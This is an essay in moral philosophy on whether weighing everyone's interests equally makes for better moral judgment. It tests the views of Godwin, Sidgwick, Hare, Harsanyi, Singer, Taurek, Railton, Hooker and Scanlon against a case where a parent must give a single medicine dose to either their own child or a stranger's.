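# Impartial Weighing as a Standard of Better Moral Judgment

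## What it means to weigh everyone equally

In ethics, to be impartial is to keep certain facts about people from influencing a decision that affects them. Usually the most important of these facts is how close they are to the person deciding. Impartiality has a strong claim to be central to morality, since a stranger's pain hurts as much as a friend's, but it is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. According to Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, most people think they may, and perhaps must, give special consideration to those they love, yet they also see the appeal of a detached view that demands equal consideration for everybody.

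Suppose two people judge the same conflict of interests, where a "judge" is anyone who forms a view about what someone ought to do. One practices equal weighing, which means she gives the same interest the same weight no matter who has it or what their relation to her is. The other practices partiality, which means he gives some people more weight or more care because they are his own. The first may be the better judge, in the way that an honest referee is better than one who supports the home team. Or the two may simply have different ethics. In that case they disagree within first-order ethics, which concerns what is right, wrong or owed, and anyone who calls the equal weigher the better judge has already taken her side.

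Suppose a parent owns one dose of a medicine that would give their own child 5 more healthy years or a stranger's child 8. The parent cannot split the dose, and the choice affects no one else.

One way to write the choice down is as a sum. Multiply each person's benefit by the weight that person gets, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the larger total:

total = (weight of own child × years gained) + (weight of stranger's child × years gained)

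With both weights at 1, keeping the dose scores 5 and giving it away scores 8, so the stranger's child gets it. If the parent's own child instead has weight *w*, and the stranger's child stays at 1, keeping the dose scores 5*w*, which exceeds 8 when *w* is above 8/5, or 1.6. At a weight of 2, for example, keeping the dose scores 10 against 8. The threshold is the ratio of the two benefits, so it varies from case to case. If the stranger's child stood to gain 20 years, the weight would have to exceed 4 to favor keeping the dose.

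Some people who value impartiality would reject even the equal-weight version of this sum. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek denied that the goods of different people add up to an overall good. If a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others, he thinks she shows them equal respect by tossing a coin, which gives each of the six the same chance. Equal weighing is one account of how to respect people equally, and other accounts rule out favouritism just as firmly.

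### Impartial toward whom, and in what

The American moral philosopher Bernard Gert defined a person A as impartial in respect R toward a group G if and only if A's actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of G gain or suffer from them. On this definition, we cannot say whether someone is impartial without specifying both the respect and the group, though people talk about impartiality as a trait that someone either has or lacks.

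The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) illustrates this with a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, while giving them far more of it than she gives anyone else's. She may also be impartial among the job candidates, but there she goes by merit, which has nothing to do with which child she protects at home. Similarly, the parent who keeps the medicine is partial between the two children in how it is used, but might be scrupulously fair among several children of their own. A person who weighs everyone equally is impartial among everyone the decision affects, with respect to every kind of interest.

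To call a decision impartial in Gert's sense is not to praise it, either. Suppose a parent has repeatedly promised an heirloom to one son, Phil, but then tosses a coin to decide whether Phil or his brother Bill should have it. The toss is impartial between the brothers, but it wrongs Phil because it ignores the promise. So defenders of equal weighing can't just point out that it is impartial. They must also argue that it excludes the right considerations, and whether it should exclude a parent's tie to a child is what is in dispute. Words like "bias" and "prejudice" tend to hide the need for this argument, because they imply that the consideration should have been excluded.

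### Rules, decisions and justifications

Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* (2010) distinguishes three of the meanings "impartiality" can have in discussions of morality.

Applying a rule impartially means following only the distinctions the rule itself makes. A rule can be applied impartially even if it requires people to favour their own friends and relatives. Hooker's example is a rule for dividing one's own time, attention and other resources, which requires choosing a friend or relative over a stranger when each would benefit about as much. Someone who follows this rule for cousins they like but not for cousins they find tiresome is not applying it impartially, because the rule does not distinguish between them.

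Impartial benevolence, used as a direct guide to action, is much more demanding. Hooker defines it as equal concern for each person's good, which means that benefits or harms of the same size matter equally, whoever receives them. On his account, a person who applied this standard to every decision would keep giving money, time and effort to strangers as long as they gained even slightly more than she lost. She would give up both kidneys and her heart if that would save three people. She would also divert her employer's money to Oxfam if she could get away with it, because equal concern does not by itself distinguish her own resources from other people's.

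Impartial justification applies to rules, dispositions or practices rather than individual decisions. A person defends them from a standpoint that favours no one, though they may themselves be thoroughly partial. For example, a rule that parents put their own children first could be justified impartially if its defence gave no special place to any particular family.

Applying moral rules impartially and acting on equal concern might amount to the same thing if morality contained a single rule, "do whatever produces the most good overall". They differ once morality also includes rules that forbid certain acts or require some preference for friends and family. Hooker thinks that good moral rules virtually always call for impartial application, but that equal concern should settle decisions directly only in some settings. The director of a world food programme has to count people of every religion,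 race and region equally (within limits, since the job doesn't permit fraud or murder), but a parent spending the family's own money doesn't have to. This is why it matters who owns the dose. If the parent were a hospital pharmacist handing out public stock, few defenders of partiality would support a weight of 1.6, or any weight above 1.

### My child, or a child

Two people can agree that there is a reason to help and still disagree about what the reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* works through a case about a phone call. A caller has reason to phone a friend because it would make the friend happy. Perhaps the reason is only that the call would make *someone* happy. Then the friendship is incidental, and a stranger who would enjoy the call just as much provides just as much reason to ring. Or perhaps it matters that the person is the caller's friend.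 Thomas Nagel wrote the two possibilities as general principles, where *p* is any person and *A* any act:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The reason in the "someone" version is agent-neutral because its condition never mentions *p*, the person who has the reason. The reason in the "*p*'s friend" version is agent-relative because its condition does mention *p*. Nagel drew this distinction in 1970, calling the two kinds of reason "objective" and "subjective". The current terms come from Derek Parfit, who explained in 1984 that an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims.

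If what matters to both parents is that a child gains healthy years, whichever child it is, they share an aim and can work out together where the dose does most good. They become opponents if each thinks that what matters is that *my* child gains them, even though they accept the same principle word for word. The parent who keeps the dose can accept that principle in good faith, granting that the other parent would have the same reason to keep it, and needn't believe that their own child is more important than other children in any sense a bystander would have to recognise.

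An agent-neutral standard does not have to weigh everyone equally, though. Hooker imagines someone who thinks the best songwriters are the most admirable people alive, and who ranks possible moral rules mainly by what they do for songwriters. This person writes no songs and has no friends who do. The standard is agent-neutral, because it sets the same aim for everyone, but it is plainly unequal. A less eccentric example is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Hooker once argued that this made it a kind of partiality toward the badly off. He has since withdrawn this objection, arguing that impartiality alone cannot settle which agent-neutral distinctions matter at the foundations of morality. Equal weighing therefore rules out not only favouritism toward one's own but also extra weight for the talented and, if one takes "the same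 interest" strictly, for the unfortunate.

### Impartialists and partialists

An impartialist holds that all justified partiality ultimately rests on impartial grounds, while a partialist holds that some partiality is morally good or required without resting on such grounds. Neither label is a good guide to how a person behaves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy subdivides both positions.

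William Godwin, the English radical who argued in 1793 that one should rescue a great benefactor of mankind from a fire before one's own mother, is its example of a strict impartialist. If only the healthy years were at stake, he would hand over the medicine. Most impartialists are less severe. Many Kantians belong here, as do contractualists, who derive moral principles from what people could agree to, and rule consequentialists, who pick rules by their overall results. They can let the parent keep the dose so long as the permission has an impartial justification somewhere underneath it. A moderate partialist may also let the parent keep it, and may be all for impartiality in courts and on hiring committees, but denies that the parent's reason needs anything impartial underneath. (A strict partialist would deny impartiality any moral role whatsoever. The position is logically possible and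 not many people hold it.)

So an impartialist and a partialist may give the medicine to the same child. They disagree about whether morally admirable partiality is ever justified without appeal to impartial reasons.

### A weight or a duty

The sum above represents partiality as a single number, which cannot capture the difference between partiality that morality allows and partiality that it demands. Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality* distinguishes the two and offers some figures for the permitted kind: a person might be free to give a long-term friend two units of happiness instead of giving a stranger five, or to keep one unit for herself instead of giving the stranger five. Read as weights, these figures imply at least 2.5 for the friend and at least 5 for oneself. But maximising with a single weight always requires one particular option, except when there is a tie. To let the parent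 choose either option, one would need a range of acceptable weights, say from 1 to 3. At a weight of 1 the dose goes to the stranger's child, and at a weight of 3 it goes to the parent's own.

It is also unclear how much extra weight a person may give to loved ones. Hooker says it would be wrong to choose one extra minute of happy life for one's mother over an extra decade for a stranger. A decade contains a little over five million minutes, so his verdict excludes only weights above five million, and nobody had proposed weights that high. Between the clear cases he finds a large grey area with vague borders. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an essay defending utilitarianism (roughly, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall), uses this vagueness to criticise the idea that partiality is fundamental, asking why the weight should be 3 and not 4.

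Many partialists would answer that they never had a multiplier in mind. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross complained that a theory built on producing the most good treats other people as though they mattered morally only as possible beneficiaries. He agreed that they are possible beneficiaries, but they may also be one's creditor, spouse, child or friend, or someone to whom one has made a promise. Each of these relations is the foundation of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty defeats it. Duties like these, owed to particular people and not to people in general, are called special obligations. Lange notes that special obligations can call for distinctive things, not just more of what strangers are owed, and that on most accounts a person who fails in one wrongs the friend or relative concerned. On the weight picture, a parent who wrongly gives the dose away has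 allocated it badly, while on the duty picture that parent has let down their own child, who now has a complaint that the stranger's child would not have had if the parent had kept the dose.

The division isn't perfectly clean. Some philosophers think our duty to our intimates is a stronger form of the general duty to do good, which does sound like a multiplier. Others think it is a separate kind of duty. Even a separate duty can give way when enough is at stake, but a partialist who believes in one need not think the verdict depends on an exchange rate between one child's years and another's. An onlooker who watched the parent keep the dose could still correctly describe the choice with a multiplier of "at least 1.6", but that description would be no evidence of how the parent reasoned.

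What "better" could mean in the question about the two judges depends in part on what moral judgments are. Realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would produce, so there are correct answers, but they don't exist independently of the procedure. Expressivists hold that the basic function of a moral judgment is to express an attitude, such as approval or a commitment to act in some way, rather than to describe a fact.

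## The case for equal weighing as a moral requirement

The most famous argument for equal weighing is a rescue case. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire that traps François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, and a chambermaid. A rescuer has time to save only one of them. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin thought had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice, which led them to treat other people better. A rescuer who counts everybody the choice affects will therefore save Fénelon. Godwin thought this would be true even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's mother, because that relationship would add nothing to the good that her survival would do.

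In later editions the mother became a father and the chambermaid a valet. Anarchy Archives' *Of Justice* reproduces one of these later texts, in which Godwin adds that the valet himself ought to die rather than let Fénelon die. Nor would Godwin have cared that the parent in the medicine case owns the dose. He regarded property as a trust for the general good, and denied that an owner may spend even a shilling on a whim. (He also ranked Fénelon above the valet for having higher faculties and so a more refined capacity for happiness. A defender of equal weighing can drop that ranking, since the thousands of readers are enough to decide the case.)

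Godwin asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could overturn the decisions of impartial truth. He thought there was none because, as he argued in a passage on gratitude, two people who each prefer their own benefactor cannot both be right, since one man cannot be both better and worse than his neighbour.

This argument works against someone who thinks his mother is objectively worth more than other people. But most partialists appeal to an agent-relative reason, which each parent in the medicine case can accept that the other has too. Two sons who act on such reasons don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when they point at different houses and say "I live there". To rule out these reasons, Godwin needs the further premise that what a person ought to do depends only on how much good each outcome contains.

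According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), Godwin compared the moral agent to a judge, who must not let family concerns affect a verdict, and later regretted not having used the starker example of Brutus, who had his own two sons executed. But by 1800 he counted his "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of *Political Justice*, and credited Hume's *Treatise* with correcting it. He came to think that affection for family is a good guide in ordinary life, partly because people know best how to help those near them, but he still insisted that Fénelon should be the one saved from the fire.

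### From equal importance to a common aim

The premise that Godwin needed is one that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, tried to supply. He began with a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of different moments, and the mere date of a moment is no reason to care about it more or less. It may be reasonable to prefer a pleasure today because next year's is uncertain, but not just because today comes first. Sidgwick then treated the good of all sentient beings in the same way, as a whole whose parts are the goods of individuals. He arrived at two principles that he considered self-evident:

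- **Equal importance:** from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other.
- **Common aim:** a rational being must aim at good generally, as far as their efforts can bring it about, and not merely at some part of it.

From these he deduced a maxim of benevolence, that each person is morally bound to give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, except where it is smaller when viewed impartially, or harder to know or achieve. In the medicine case, equal importance implies that 8 healthy years for the stranger's child is a better outcome than 5 for the parent's own. The conclusion that the parent should hand over the dose also requires the common aim.

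Sidgwick compared the certainty of these principles to that of the axiom that equals added to equals give equals. He had looked for the same certainty in "I ought to keep my promises" and not found it. He knew that ordinary morality seems to require less benevolence than his maxim does, and he explained the difference on practical grounds. Even someone aiming at universal good, he argued, should mostly look after a limited number of people, generally those closest to them. To show that ordinary people accept the maxim at bottom, he imagined asking a "plain man" whether it would be right to pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anybody else. Sidgwick was confident that the man would say no.

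Sidgwick may well have been right about how the plain man would answer. But the question was about selfishness, and the parent who keeps the dose isn't being selfish. If Sidgwick had asked the plain man whether he might choose his *daughter's* happiness over a stranger's somewhat greater happiness, the answer would have been much harder to predict.

Nagel accepts equal importance but questions the common aim. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he grants that nobody's good counts for more than anybody else's from the universe's standpoint, and that people can imagine taking up that standpoint. He doubts that it should dominate their decisions. Each person also has their own life to live, which may give them reasons that don't derive from that standpoint. A parent could read about the same choice in another city and sincerely hope that the dose goes to the child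 who would gain 8 years, but it wouldn't follow that the parent must give away their own dose.

According to the encyclopedia, Sidgwick's phrase "as a rational being" leaves it unclear whether he meant that people are rationally required to aim at the general good or only morally required to. On the moral reading, he could accept that Nagel's parent has good reasons for keeping the dose but deny that they are moral reasons. Many partialists would reject even this, because they think parents morally *owe* their children special care, so the parent who keeps the dose may be doing what morality requires.

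Sidgwick could fall back on the comparison with prudence and argue that if it is irrational to favour today just because it is today, perhaps it is irrational to favour a child just because she is mine. But a person who makes a sacrifice today can be compensated next year because the same person lives through both, whereas nobody lives through both children's lives. John Rawls later made this difference central to his objection that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Sidgwick himself ended the *Methods* unable to prove that a consistent egoist, who refuses to move from "my good" to "good", is irrational.

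Ross's prima facie duties suggest a more modest reading of the common aim, on which producing good is one duty among several and a duty to one's child can outweigh it. That version is hard to deny, but it doesn't require equal weighing. Sidgwick's stronger version has to rest on a claim to self-evidence that is shaky by his own standards, since he thought disagreement among competent judges should reduce confidence in a supposed axiom.

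### What follows from treating like cases alike

The impartialist would do better to derive equal weighing from something partialists can't reject. An obvious candidate is the principle that like cases call for like treatment. In Sidgwick's formulation, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must reasonably explain the difference in treatment.

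Philosophers call this feature of moral judgments universalizability, and it is easy to expect too much from it. Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, has argued that anyone who judges from a universal point of view must accept that their own interests don't count for more simply because they are their own. In one sense this is right. "I may do this to you because I am Peter Singer" is not a moral reason. But consider this rule:

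For any person *p* and any child *c*, if *c* is *p*'s child, then *p* should favour *c*.

The rule "every parent should favour their own child" contains no names and gives the stranger the same permission or duty as the parent. Parenthood is a difference in circumstances of the kind that Sidgwick's principle allows. The rule is therefore as universal as "everyone should weigh all children equally", and even "everyone should look after themselves first" passes the test. Universalizability does exclude keeping the dose for one's own child while condemning the stranger for doing the same.

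Sidgwick thought the principle only puts a burden of proof on someone who treats another person in a way they would complain of being treated themselves. He said that it belongs to rival systems of ethics as much as to utilitarianism, and that utilitarianism needs the axiom of benevolence as well.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought he could get much further by combining universality with a claim about what "ought" means. The mature version of his argument, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), applies to the dose roughly as follows.

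1. To say sincerely that one ought to keep the dose is to prescribe keeping it, and to prescribe the same for every situation with the same general features, whoever occupies each position.
2. These situations include an imaginary one in which the parent making the judgment is in the position of the stranger's child, with that child's body, prospects and desires.
3. To know fully what that would be like, the parent must form a present preference about what should happen to them in that position, as strong as the preference the child has.
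4. The parent now holds both children's preferences as if they were their own, and it is rational to act on the stronger.

If the strength of each preference matches the years at stake, 8 beats 5. Hare has turned a conflict between people into a conflict within one person, who settles it as they would settle any choice between two of their own desires. The partialist can't reply just by pointing out that their rule is universal. Hare agrees that it is, but thinks that the parent will stop prescribing it after imagining every position properly. (He thought everyday principles could still favour one's own, for reasons of usefulness.)

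The step from knowing a preference to sharing it is doubtful. A woman can know how badly she would want to drive home after six drinks and still prefer now that, in that situation, her friends hide the keys. Hare could answer that he counts only preferences that survive full information and prudence, which her wish to drive would not. The last step seems more vulnerable. Partialists see their conviction that parents owe their children special care as a view about which desires a parent should act on, not as one more desire that others can outvote. Hare's procedure can treat this conviction only as a preference, and partialists have no reason to accept that unless they already accept something close to utilitarianism.

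Singer developed his own doubts about Hare. In an interview published on the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, he said that Hare had made the role of reason in ethics part of the grammar of moral language, and that this "wasn't really enough for me". After some years he turned to Sidgwick instead.

### An equal chance of being either child

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi based moral judgment on self-interest under uncertainty instead of benevolence. He proposed that to judge morally between two arrangements, a person should ask which they would choose for themselves if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. A rational person facing a risky choice maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. They will therefore choose the arrangement with the higher average utility, which is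 also the one with the higher total when the number of people is fixed.

Taking healthy years as the measure of utility, someone with an even chance of being either child would compare:

- stranger's child gets the dose: ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 years
- parent's child gets the dose: ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 years

They would want the dose to go to the stranger's child. The argument is attractive because it replaces a question about what we owe others with one about what we want for ourselves, and it doesn't appeal to generosity.

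The equal weights, however, come from the equal chances. Let *q* be the chance of being the parent's own child. Keeping the dose is the better gamble when 5*q* is greater than 8(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 8/13, about 62 percent. At that threshold the odds are 8 to 5, or 1.6 to 1, and 1.6 was also the weight above which a partial parent would keep the dose, so the probabilities act as weights. Harsanyi makes them equal because he holds that a moral judgment should not depend on who one happens to be. The partialist denies this if it means that parents must ignore whose parents they are.

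Harsanyi published another argument in 1955 that doesn't use the imaginary lottery. He assumed that each individual's preferences, and those of a moral observer, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. He proved that the observer must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The result is remarkable because none of these assumptions involves adding utilities across people. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. An observer who counted one child double could satisfy these conditions, so Harsanyi had to add a separate assumption that the observer treats individuals symmetrically.

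People also disagree about how to choose behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls argued that people who don't know their place in society should make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose that, without the dose, the parent's child has 2 healthy years left and the stranger's child has 10. If the parent keeps the dose, the children get 7 and 10 years, an average of 8.5. If the parent gives it away, they get 2 and 18, an average of 10. Harsanyi's chooser would give it away, while a chooser following Rawls's rule would keep it, because 7 is better than 2. Neither of them is favouring anyone. Harsanyi replied that a person who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street, which seems right as a criticism of the extreme rule, but there are plenty of less extreme ways to be cautious. (His own utilities already reflect a person's attitude to risk. Healthy years can stand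 in for them only if an extra year is worth as much to someone who already has many as to someone who has few, and critics such as Amartya Sen have questioned whether utilities defined this way measure how well off people are at all.)

Even if Harsanyi is right, he has described only what a chooser with no particular child would want, so he hasn't settled Nagel's question about the parent of a particular child.

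### Distance, species and kinship

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, tried to reach a demanding conclusion without a theory of this kind. He was writing in November 1971, when nine million refugees in East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. His argument needs only a few premises:

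1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up (new clothes, for instance, when the old ones are still warm) is not of comparable importance.

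Singer thinks people who can afford to give to famine relief ought to do so, and that failing to give is wrong rather than merely ungenerous. He argues that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial next to a child's death. Singer then argues that it makes no difference if the child is ten thousand miles away. Any principle of impartiality or equality, he says, forbids us to discriminate against people merely because they are far from us. He also denies that the obligation shrinks because millions of others could give too. If everyone gave £5 there might be enough, but most people won't give, so a donor who stops at £5 leaves people to die whom another gift could save.

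Singer's argument about distance is convincing, but he compares a nearby child in a pond with a distant child in Bengal, and both are strangers to the passer-by. A partialist can agree that these children have equal claims while holding that one's own child has a stronger claim than either. The second premise leaves room for this view, since Singer counts doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a moral good, as possible sacrifices of comparable importance. Partialists will say that failing one's own child can be such a sacrifice.

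Most of what Singer wants from affluent people follows even if equal weighing is false, so rejecting it helps partialists less than it might seem to. Even a parent who gave their own child's pleasure in a new coat a hundred times the weight of a stranger's similar pleasure could hardly think that it outweighed a stranger's life.

Singer also considers the objection that almost nobody judges as he does. He answers that how people judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is true, and that the conclusion follows unless someone rejects the principle or finds a mistake in the argument. This is fair up to a point, but the principle gets much of its plausibility from how readers judge the pond case. Their judgments about parents and children are at least as firm, so if their judgment about the pond counts as evidence, these judgments should count too.

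Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests defends equal weighing more directly. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, so human equality can't rest on their being equal in these respects. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer concludes that equality is a prescription about how to treat people rather than a description of them, and cites the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's formula that each is to count for one. He adds in *Equality for Animals?* that only a principle like equal consideration can cover all human beings despite their differences, and that such a principle can't be limited to human beings. Under this principle, a pain of a given intensity and duration counts the same whatever the race, sex or species of the one who feels it.

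This is a strong argument against anyone who gives people less weight because of what they are like. But a partial parent need not think that a stranger's child is less clever or less sensitive to pain. She gives her own child extra weight because of their relation. The impartialist has a good answer, which is that a racist can also appeal to a relation and say he favours white people only because they are *his* people. Partialists therefore have to explain why parenthood justifies extra weight and race doesn't. Equal weighing avoids this problem because it allows extra weight for neither, which is probably a large part of its appeal.

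### Whether benefits add up

Sidgwick, Hare and Harsanyi all end up adding together the goods of different people. Taurek thinks this is a mistake about equality, because a policy of saving five swimmers rather than one gives the one no chance. His lifeguard tosses a coin instead. The medicine case doesn't raise this issue, since there is only one child on each side. It would if the dose could either give one child 8 years or be divided to give five children 2 years each. Equal weighing would then favour the five, by 10 years to 8, although each of them would gain only a quarter as much as the one.

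Taurek's own example, from *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), is also about a drug. David needs all of it to survive, and each of five other people needs only a fifth. Taurek argues that if the drug belongs to David, he may use it to save himself. If he may do that, then a different owner with no special duty to the five may take David's side and give it to him. But this could hardly be permissible if everybody had to recognise that five deaths were worse than one. The five deaths are worse for the five people who would die, while David's death is worse for him, and no one suffers a loss five times as great as his. An owner who cares equally about all six, with no ties to any of them, should therefore toss a coin.

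Derek Parfit answered in 1978 that numbers count *because* each person counts equally. If each of the five matters as much as the one, then giving each the same weight makes saving the five matter more. Taurek would reject adding the weights together, so Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a reply that tries to avoid it. When there is one person on each side, everyone agrees that a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, she does what she would have done without the newcomer, who can complain that her life has made no difference. To give the newcomer's life positive weight, the rescuer has to let it break the tie and save the two.

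This is the most influential answer to Taurek, and it brings out an odd implication of his view, that the rescuer should toss the same coin for one against a million. But it isn't decisive. Under Taurek's coin toss, the newcomer gets a 50 percent chance of rescue like everyone else, so it is not quite true that the rescuer has ignored her. Michael Otsuka has also objected that her claim tips the balance only when the rescuer considers it together with her companion's, which looks like adding claims after all. A compromise is to draw one of the six swimmers at random and save whichever group that person belongs to. The single swimmer then has a one-in-six chance and the five have a five-in-six chance, so numbers matter and everyone has some chance of rescue.

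Taurek's argument is also an awkward place to start in the dispute over partiality, because it relies on the claims that David may favour himself and that a bystander may take his side. Godwin, who thought the valet should die for Fénelon, would have said that David should give up the drug.

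## Impartial theories that approve of partial conduct

Godwin and Sidgwick both came to think that a person who cared equally about everyone's good would still spend most of her life looking after a few people. Later impartialists explained in more detail how she could do both. They still based their theories on equal concern, but applied it to habits of thought, character, or the rules a society teaches its children, rather than to individual decisions.

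### Two levels of thinking

Under Hare's argument about universal prescriptions, the parent's own child would lose the medicine, but Hare didn't expect parents to reason this way in everyday life. In *Moral Thinking* he divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people act on fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature, such as keeping promises and looking after one's children. At the critical level, they choose those principles by asking which ones would best satisfy everyone's preferences, counted equally, if ordinary people accepted them.

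Hare imagined an "archangel" who could think critically all the time, a being with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Human beings are short of time and information, and good at finding reasons for what they already wanted to do. They usually do more good by sticking to well-chosen principles than by working out each case afresh.

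Hare thought that if mothers cared equally about all the children in the world, the responsibility would be spread so thinly that children would be worse looked after than they are now. Someone thinking critically would therefore want parents to be strongly attached to their own children and to feel guilty when they neglect them.

Hare reserved critical thinking for unusual cases and for conflicts between principles. The medicine case is unusual because the parent knows exactly what each child would gain. An archangel would give the dose away. Hare might well have advised a human parent to be more cautious, since people who feel sure they have found an exception are often mistaken, but this doubt about the parent's reliability doesn't make keeping the dose the better act.

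### Knowing what one's own people need

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) defends favouring one's family without dividing moral thought into levels. Jackson holds that the right act is the one with the highest expected value given what the person believes at the time. His example is a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will give partial relief. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows one of the other drugs would do more good.

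Jackson then compares two ways of policing a football crowd. The officers could roam the whole ground, going wherever they think they can do most good, or each could take charge of one sector. Sectors usually work better, because officers get to know their own part of the crowd and don't all run toward the same scuffle. An officer who stays in her sector needn't think that the people in it matter more than anyone else, and she should leave it if something bad enough happens elsewhere. Jackson thinks family and friends are like a sector. People know what those close to them need and how they will respond to help. People can also predict that they will still be willing to help their family and friends next year.

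Suppose the parent is sure that their own child would gain 5 years from the dose, but thinks the stranger's child has a 60 percent chance of gaining 8. The expected gains are 5 years and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 years, so a parent who gives both children equal weight will give the dose to their own child. That parent should give it to the stranger's child once the chance rises above 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

Jackson's argument is a good defence of much of family life, but it supports favouring the people one knows well, whether or not they are one's own. A nurse may know far more about a patient she has treated for years than about her nephew, and a donor does not need to know a famine victim personally if a competent charity knows what the victim needs. The argument is therefore weakest in the kind of case Singer described, where the donor can be fairly confident of doing good and the difference in benefit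 is enormous.

### Juan and Linda

Jackson's argument would be an odd motive for a husband to give. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a husband, John, who gives something close to it. When friends admire his devotion to his wife, Anne, he explains that people should help one another when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. He adds that he has great affection for her, so helping her is no burden. Anne might reasonably be hurt. John is neither selfish nor insincere, but "it's Anne" is never a reason for him until he has connected it to a general principle. Railton calls this kind of distance alienation.

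He approaches the problem through a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think less about the score and more about the game. The player comes to love tennis for its own sake and wins more often, though he would have gone back to his old approach if his results had got worse. His wish to win still influences how he plays, but he no longer thinks about it during matches.

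Railton thinks concern for the general good can work in the same way. Subjective consequentialism, as he defines it, requires people to try to work out which available act would do the most good whenever they face a choice. Under objective consequentialism, an act is right if it would in fact do the most good, however the person chose it. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading the life that does the most good, and is willing to stop calculating whenever calculation would interfere with that.

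Railton gives the example of Juan, whose friend remarks on his concern for his wife, Linda. Juan replies that he loves her, that he even likes her, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. He doesn't mention the wider world until the friend asks about needier people. He then says that the world is better for having relationships like theirs, and that people who try to save it by themselves burn out. Juan's motives meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He doesn't ordinarily act for the sake of doing what's right, but he would seek a different sort of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible.

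Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he buys a ticket for an extra visit. The fare could have paid Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton stipulates that this would have done more good, even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any damage to the marriage. Juan knows this and goes anyway. Railton's verdict is that he acts wrongly, but perhaps from the best character available to him. A Juan who could have stayed at home and written the cheque would have been less devoted to Linda, and might have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his whole life. (By "wrong" Railton means only that Juan could have done something better. He doesn't think the visit is without merit, or that anyone must blame Juan for it.)

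### Partial rules with an impartial defence

A rule consequentialist can say that Juan does nothing wrong. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker argues that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the great majority of each new generation accepted it. Those results include the burden of teaching the code. Teaching children to care about everybody equally would take enormous effort and would probably fail with many of them. A code that lets people favour family and friends, and requires parents to look after their own children, is easier to teach and gives each child somebody to rely on. Hooker's theory thus gives impartial reasons for a code that allows partial conduct and sometimes requires it.

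Railton rejects this theory because the best rules might lead to terrible results in a world where few other people follow them. Hooker's code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, which deals with the worst of these cases but not with smaller ones like Juan's ticket, where someone could do somewhat more good by breaking a rule whose only purpose seems to be to do good. Hooker replies that he accepts his theory because it fits people's considered moral convictions, and ties them together, better than its rivals do, not because of an overriding aim of producing the most good. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the conviction that parents may favour their children part of the evidence for the theory. A partialist can fairly point out that the conviction must then have some credibility even without the impartial defence.

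Contractualists don't need to add up benefits. Brian Barry, in a 1995 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that consequentialists apply to all conduct a kind of impartiality that common sense requires only of judges and bureaucrats doing their jobs. He thought impartiality belongs at the second order, in the choice of principles that free and equal people could all reasonably accept. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply this test, Scanlon compares the objections that people in different positions would have to a principle with the objections that others would have to the alternatives.

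A principle could require owners of medicine always to give it to whoever would gain most. Parents could object that everything they own would always be subject to other people's claims, and that they could never simply act on their love for their children. Children could object that they could not count on any adult for special help. A principle that lets parents favour their own children to some extent avoids these objections, and it also benefits the stranger's child if her parents are able to help her.

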